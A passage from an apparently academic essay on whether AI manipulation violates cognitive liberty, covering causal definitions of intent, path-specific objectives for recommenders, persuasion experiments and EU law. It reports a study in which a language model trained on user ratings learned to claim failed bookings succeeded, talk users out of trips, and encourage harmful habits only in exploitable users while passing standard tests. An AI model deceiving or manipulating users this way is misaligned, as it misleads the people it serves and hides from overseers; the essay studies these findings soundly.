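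In the two-post example, the recommender shows B for a total of 1.4. If her tastes were going to shift whatever it showed her, A would earn 0.6 now and 0.9 later, for a total of 1.5, which beats 1.4. The recommender shows B only because of the shift, so by this definition it intends to affect her tastes. A third post might earn 0.7 now and change her tastes just as much, but leave later clicks at 0.6. The recommender would choose it over A for the immediate clicks alone, and the change in her tastes would be a side effect.

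This calculation assumes that the recommender represents her tastes and predicts how they will change. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intent relative to an agent's beliefs and preferences, which researchers often can't determine from a trained system. Carroll and colleagues suggest a behavioural test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. One could retrain the recommender in a simulation where B no longer raises later clicks. If it went back to A, that would be evidence that it had been showing B to cause the shift.

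### Is post B manipulation on Ienca's account?

If the designers wanted clicks and never thought about anyone's tastes, then B, like the Instagram engineer's algorithm, isn't digital manipulation as Ienca defines it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines manipulation by AI in almost the same words and would also exclude both.

He could instead accept the system's formal intent as satisfying his intentionality condition. This would be a substantial change, since the condition would no longer identify anyone to blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety whatever intent one attributes to it. But the change would let Ienca say that B's effect on the user is not accidental, because the optimiser selected B for that effect.

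Even then, the numbers don't show whether B is manipulation. B might be a clear introduction to chess that leaves the user keen to read more, or a false story that leaves her frightened and checking for updates. Both could produce 0.5 clicks now and 0.9 later, but only the false story plausibly violates her autonomy. The platform gains 0.2 clicks either way, and the table doesn't show whether she is better or worse off, or whether she knows what is happening. On the view that manipulation needs no intention, the false story could count as manipulation without any change to the definition, while the chess introduction still would not.

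### Removing the incentive

It would be hard to decide which tastes a recommender should encourage. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose avoiding that decision by not rewarding the system for changing users' tastes. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective scores each action by its effects on reward along every path except those through the delicate part.

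Suppose the user's tastes are delicate and A is the default action. The system then scores B as if her tastes were what they would have been after A, which gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A scores 1.2, so the system shows A. The system can still respond if her tastes change for some other reason, but it has no incentive to change them itself.

A system that gets no credit for changing a user's tastes may still change them. If B earned 0.7 clicks now, it would score 1.3 and win, and her tastes would shift as before. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose at random. The method is safe only if unmotivated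 influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. A user who objects to the change in her tastes may care little that the system got no credit for it.

### Manipulation learned in training

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn manipulation from ordinary user ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. It talked to simulated users, who in effect gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations and covered therapy, booking tickets, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

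Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

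In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward harmful advice. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This was hard to detect, because standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the trained model switched from lying to a subtler tactic, talking users out of their trips.

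The booking results fit Kenton and colleagues' definition well, since the model got better ratings by giving people false beliefs. The therapy results are less clear, because those users already wanted to smoke or gamble and the model told them what they wanted to hear. Williams and colleagues call the general phenomenon "feedback gaming", partly because the model exploits flaws in how users rate it and doesn't need to make lasting changes to their values. Post B, by contrast, is rewarded only because it changes the user.

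The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setup for advice about risky behaviour was unrealistic. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it, but not how often real users would reward such behaviour. The same pattern appeared in larger models from Google. The model's written reasoning often justified misleading users as being for their own good, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about its intent, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

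On Ienca's account, a company that trained a chatbot this way in good faith would not be manipulating anyone, even if the chatbot picked out the users who were easiest to mislead.

### More recent definitions and tests

Later research has focused more on measuring manipulation than on defining it causally. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions manipulation only as a concept that earlier work expressed in causal models. *CogManip* (2026), a test of language models in extended conversations, defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. It divides manipulation into 15 strategies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a weaker claim about secrecy, describing manipulation as often covert.

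In the largest of these studies, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model, and rated it again. They then chose whether to act on their view, including with money. The model had a hidden goal in each conversation. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards.

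The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. This supports treating process and outcome separately, as Ienca does by listing autonomy and asymmetry as different conditions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. Because the researchers supplied the hidden goal, the study concerns what a model can do when someone directs it, not what it might learn to do by itself.

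### What the formal definitions leave open

All the causal definitions depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit a man and stop. The person who diverts it counts as intending the man's death if one variable covers both the collision and his death, but only the collision if the model separates them. Similarly, if a diagram of the recommender has no variable for the user's tastes, the system counts as intending only to raise later clicks, and no influence on her meets the definition. Splitting "tastes" into what she knows and what she fears would help distinguish the chess post from the false story, but someone has to decide where to separate knowledge from fear. A trained system may also represent people in ways that match neither category.

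A path-specific objective also needs an account of how a person would have changed without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a recommender that the designers trust, estimating how tastes usually develop, or holding tastes fixed. The choice makes no difference in the two-post example, because it adds the same later clicks to both scores, but over a longer period it can matter a great deal. If a recommender is always scored against a beginner's tastes, offering her harder material as she improves will do little to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues question what having no recommender would mean, since it could be posts in date order, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. If people would have become more polarised on their own, their natural development may not be the right standard.

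Covertness is hard to measure because a person might be unaware of several things. Klenk asks whether the psychological mechanism must be hidden, or the way the influence was produced. If hiding how it was produced were enough, any unlabelled AI-written message would count as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues add that people may not know about the system's training, or that a system is operating at all. Asking people what they noticed is unreliable, since they may misunderstand the software, and the question can prompt them to say the software influenced them. Researchers could instead test how well people predict what the system will do. But someone may know that angry posts keep her scrolling and still not notice when it is happening.

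## Whether AI manipulation violates cognitive liberty

Ienca presents digital manipulation as a violation of cognitive liberty, a right that no human rights treaty yet names. The scholars who first proposed the right were thinking of drugs and devices that act directly on the brain. A false countdown timer on a web page influences a person only through what she sees, so Ienca has to extend the right before he can apply it to online influence.

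### From brain technology to web pages

Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia developed the idea of cognitive liberty in the early 2000s, in debates about brain imaging and drugs that improve thinking. In 2004 Sententia defined it as the right to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process". She saw it as an update of freedom of thought for a time when other people can monitor and alter how a brain works. She worried mainly about the state, and argued that it could not forcibly manipulate citizens' minds without violating the US Constitution.

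In 2013 the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz distinguished two freedoms within cognitive liberty, which he also called "mental self-determination". People may use neurotechnology to change their own mental states, and they may refuse to let others use it on them. A government that bans a student from taking a drug to help her concentrate restricts her freedom to alter her own mind without interfering with her thinking, whereas a flatmate who slips the drug into her coffee does interfere with it.

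The insurance company's timer concerns freedom from interference. But a smoker might install an app that, with his agreement, exaggerates the danger of every cigarette. A law against all software that bypasses reason would protect other people from interference but would also restrict his freedom to alter his own mind.

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed cognitive liberty as one of four new rights, alongside mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They considered cognitive liberty only as freedom from interference, specifically the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. They acknowledged that hypnosis and psychoactive drugs had threatened the mind long before neurotechnology, but argued that neurotechnology gives others much greater access to the mind and control over it.

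In a 2018 Scientific American article, Ienca and Effy Vayena extended the right to cognitive liberty to cover online influence. They pointed out that companies can influence people's choices without reading their brains, by mining the data people share online, and asked whether the digital world needs its own threshold for cognitive liberty. In *On Neurorights* (2021), Ienca observes that most definitions of the right, including Bublitz's, cover only neurotechnology. He calls the 2018 version "medium-independent" because it includes changes to mental states that come about through social media.

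That version even includes "unintended" changes. If Ienca means changes that nobody designed, the Instagram engineer's algorithm could violate its users' cognitive liberty without manipulating them in his sense. This would answer the complaint that his definition leaves those users unprotected. But then whether someone's rights have been violated wouldn't depend on whether anyone manipulated them.

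### The argument step by step

One can reconstruct the argument from Ienca's definition of digital manipulation and his earlier work on the right:

1. People have a right to control their own minds, which includes freedom from interference by others.
2. An influence can interfere with that control without acting on the brain directly.
3. Digital manipulation aims to bypass reason, so when it succeeds it takes away some of that control.
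4. Such interference violates the right if it is significant and nothing justifies it.
5. Some digital manipulation is significant and unjustified.
6. Therefore, some digital manipulation violates cognitive liberty.

The conclusion doesn't depend on Ienca's claim that AI makes manipulation more likely or more severe. That claim helps show that the problem is serious enough to need a right of its own.

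Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel give a reason to resist, or at least limit, the second premise. They distinguish direct interventions, such as an implanted electrode, from indirect ones, which people perceive through their senses. Someone who reads a misleading advertisement can notice what it is doing, question it and ignore it, which she can't do with an electrode.

*The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) agrees with critics that this distinction is only a rough guide to how much control a person has. A device could send information straight into someone's brain and still leave her free to assess it. Cassinadri concludes that direct and indirect influences can both violate cognitive liberty if they don't engage a person's rational thought. This conclusion supports Ienca's extension of the right, but it makes the violation a matter of degree. The insurance customer could have found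 out that the timer was false, so she had more control than a patient with an electrode.

A right against every influence that bypasses reason would be absurdly broad. Cassinadri gives the example of a perfume that slightly affects other people's emotions, which violates nobody's rights. A perfume that made everyone fall in love with its inventor would be different. The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggests judging an influence's significance by how many mental states it changes, how central they are to the person, and how large and lasting the change is. The timer is a minor interference by those criteria, because it produces one false belief, about a deadline, and she may forget that belief the same day. A news feed that gradually made someone afraid of her neighbours would be much more serious. Cassinadri concedes that nobody has found a clear threshold for significance, so the argument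 can't show that all digital manipulation violates the right.

Ienca's asymmetry condition also fits the argument poorly. If cognitive liberty is a right to control one's own mind, it shouldn't matter who gains from the influence. The clinic's false deadline takes as much control from its patient as the insurance company's takes from its customer, even though the patient benefits. On Cassinadri's account, an influence can violate cognitive liberty without harming anyone, but it violates the right to mental integrity only if it causes mental harm. An unequal outcome may well make manipulation worse, but the reason would have to be something like unfairness rather than loss of control.

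### Does manipulation need a new right?

Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, similarly argues for a right to mental self-determination. He notes that there is no agreement on which existing right AI manipulation violates. Privacy lets people withhold information and freedom of expression lets them voice a thought, but he argues that neither protects the process of forming one.

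Unlike Ienca, Faraoni thinks manipulation by AI is fundamentally different from anything people can do to each other. A cafeteria manager can arrange the food only one way at a time, but software can in effect rearrange it for each person. Faraoni argues that this power calls for a new right because it is unprecedented.

Ienca can't argue that way, because he holds that the difference is a matter of degree. On his view, if the insurance company violates cognitive liberty, so does the shop assistant who invents a rival buyer. This position is consistent, but it makes an old sales trick a possible human rights violation. Ienca and Andorno themselves warn against "rights inflation", the habit of calling everything desirable a human right, which makes people take all human rights less seriously.

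In *On Neurorights*, Ienca suggests treating neurorights by default as new interpretations of existing rights, and recognising a new right only if it passes certain tests. One test he cites, from the legal scholar Philip Alston, is that a right must be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Cognitive liberty may have trouble passing this test as long as nobody can say how much interference is too much.

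### Is AI more likely to get past people's defences?

Recent experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds, but this does not establish that they manipulate them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

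In the average condition, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the features that might make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |
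| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts what will persuade (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The small effect of personal information is some evidence against the fear that AI manipulates people by finding their individual weaknesses. But the models in this experiment used people's political views and demographic details to argue about policy, whereas Ienca and Vayena were writing about Cambridge Analytica, which built psychological profiles from Facebook data. An insurer that detects a customer's anxiety and hurries her into a purchase is doing something quite different, and the experiment doesn't show how well that works.

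The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which looks more like rational persuasion than manipulation. But more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

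The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, somebody who hears more than twenty claims in nine minutes can't check them all, and may be swayed by how many there are. The experiment measured persuasion in the broad sense rather than manipulation, because it recorded changes in opinion without separating people who had weighed good reasons from people whom the model had misled or overwhelmed.

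The same is true of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature on the same day. More than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

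Showing that AI makes manipulation more severe would require comparing how manipulative software and a manipulative person affect people's reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could become more persuasive than the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly, but they compared models with one another and with written messages. Ienca's claim that AI makes manipulation more likely is easier to defend, since software can reach far more people than a shop assistant even if each attempt is no more effective.

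### Ligthart's case against relying on manipulation

Other scholars have argued that manipulation falls under the existing right to freedom of thought, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights protect. One principle lawyers derive from this right is that nobody may "impermissibly alter" another person's thoughts. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre and the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones take it to include a right against manipulation. Ligthart (2025) argues in *Enslaving Minds* that this is a mistake.

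He also objects that the concept of manipulation is too unclear. He quotes Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2022 that a legal right not to be manipulated "runs into serious challenges", partly because any definition risks covering too much. Sunstein has since argued that an approximate definition is enough for the law, but philosophers and lawyers are no closer to agreeing on a definition. *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* (2026) still finds no consensus on what algorithmic manipulation is or how it works.

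Ligthart also points out that human rights law rarely uses the concept of manipulation. Legal commentators usually write about interference with thought or coercion. A right against manipulation would also be too narrow, because someone can alter another person's thoughts without manipulating her, by threatening her or changing her brain chemistry.

His most important objection concerns absolute rights, which allow no exceptions. Lawyers usually regard freedom of thought as absolute when it protects what a person thinks rather than how she expresses it. But most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes justified, as when an interrogator manipulates someone into revealing where a bomb is hidden. If all manipulation violated an absolute right, the interrogator could never be justified. So either the right isn't absolute or some manipulation doesn't violate it.

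### Exploitation as an alternative

Ligthart suggests that exploitation would be a better basis for absolute protection, because international law already prohibits its worst forms, such as slavery, without exception. He borrows three conditions that the legal scholar Marija Jovanovic uses to identify modern slavery: the exploiter abuses someone's vulnerability, gains excessively from what that person does, and does so over time. Ligthart doubts that the last condition should apply to the mind, because secretly giving someone a drug that makes her fall in love would be a serious violation even if it happened only once.

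"Excessive gain" resembles Ienca's asymmetry of outcome but is harder to meet. The insurance sale meets Ienca's condition on any reading, but whether the company's gain is excessive depends on what would have been fair, and a court might well decide that the customer's 15-euro loss is too small to matter. Ligthart's example of a clear case is a highly addictive game that makes large profits while damaging its players' finances and mental health. Software that plays on smokers' weaknesses to help them quit probably wouldn't qualify, since they lose at most the pleasure of smoking.

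A test of excessive gain also excludes honest sales, unlike the weakest reading of asymmetry. But the test requires a theory of fairness, whereas Ienca's condition requires only a comparison of outcomes. Ligthart acknowledges that weighing one party's gains against the other's losses fits uneasily with an absolute right. One could reply that a court would weigh these only to decide whether exploitation had occurred, and that if it had, no public benefit could justify it.

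The two approaches also treat consent differently. If manipulation is wrong because it violates autonomy, a person can usually permit it, as the insurance customer did when she asked the company to hurry her with deadlines. International law treats exploitation as an offence against human dignity, and nobody can validly consent to slavery. A ban on exploiting people's minds could therefore apply even when they consent. It would protect players who accept an addictive game's terms without understanding them, but it could also limit the freedom to alter one's own mind, which Sententia and Bublitz considered half of cognitive liberty.

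### Two layers of protection

The objection about absolute rights is much weaker if the law protects the mind in two layers, as Bublitz argues it already does. A relative right to mental integrity covers a wide range of interference, but courts can weigh that right against other people's rights and interests. Freedom of thought adds absolute protection against the worst interference. The interrogator's trick would then interfere with the terrorist's mental integrity, but saving lives could justify it.

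Nynke Keese and Mark Leiser apply this idea to manipulation online. They would limit absolute protection to cases where a practice undermines a person's mental autonomy in a "sufficiently 'global' manner". They would consider how well hidden the influence is, how vulnerable the person is, how important the affected thoughts are, and how often and for how long it occurs. A hidden campaign that changed someone's political convictions over several months might qualify, but a false countdown timer wouldn't.

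Ligthart accepts that protection should have two layers. He asks how to draw the line between them and offers exploitation as part of the answer.

Ligthart's point about absoluteness may not affect Ienca, who relies on cognitive liberty rather than freedom of thought. Ienca and Andorno note that most human rights are relative, and Ienca could say that cognitive liberty is too. He would then have to accept that some digital manipulation interferes with the right without violating it. He may find it harder to keep the two rights separate, though, since *On Neurorights* classes cognitive liberty as a derivative of freedom of thought. If cognitive liberty inherits the absolute status of freedom of thought, Ligthart's objection applies to Ienca as well.

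Ienca's account is open to the objection that manipulation is an unclear concept. In 2021 he wrote that manipulation "appears elusive to a clear definition". He tries to define it with four conditions, but a court would still have to decide how to interpret them.

### What the law already prohibits

Official documents that mention cognitive liberty or similar rights are mostly about neurotechnology. Ienca reports that a 2019 recommendation from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes provisions on cognitive liberty, but the recommendation isn't legally binding. In 2021 Chile's Senate approved a constitutional reform that makes mental integrity a fundamental right. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* (2026) argues that EU legislation focuses on data protection and online commerce and doesn't explicitly protect people's cognitive processes.

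The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The prohibition applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

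The distortion can be the objective of the technique or merely its effect. In this respect the Act is broader than Ienca's definition of digital manipulation, which requires intent. But the word "purposefully" makes it arguable whether the Act covers software that learned to deceive people without anyone wanting it to. The Act also applies whether or not the company gained anything.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and are likely to cause significant harm. Ligthart reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "vulnerabilities" broadly, to include cognitive and emotional ones. But the prohibition protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. One example in the guidelines is addictive games that exploit children's lack of self-control. Under the guidelines, harm can be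 physical, psychological, financial or economic.

*Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* argues that the Act's imprecise definitions and regulatory gaps make it hard to hold anyone responsible. In the insurance case, for example, the company deliberately deceives its customer and impairs her decision, but a loss of 15 euros is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if thousands of other customers lose the same amount. Her anxiety about travel also does not place her in one of the groups that Article 5(1)(b) protects. She can instead rely on EU consumer law, which already forbids traders to hurry customers by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end.
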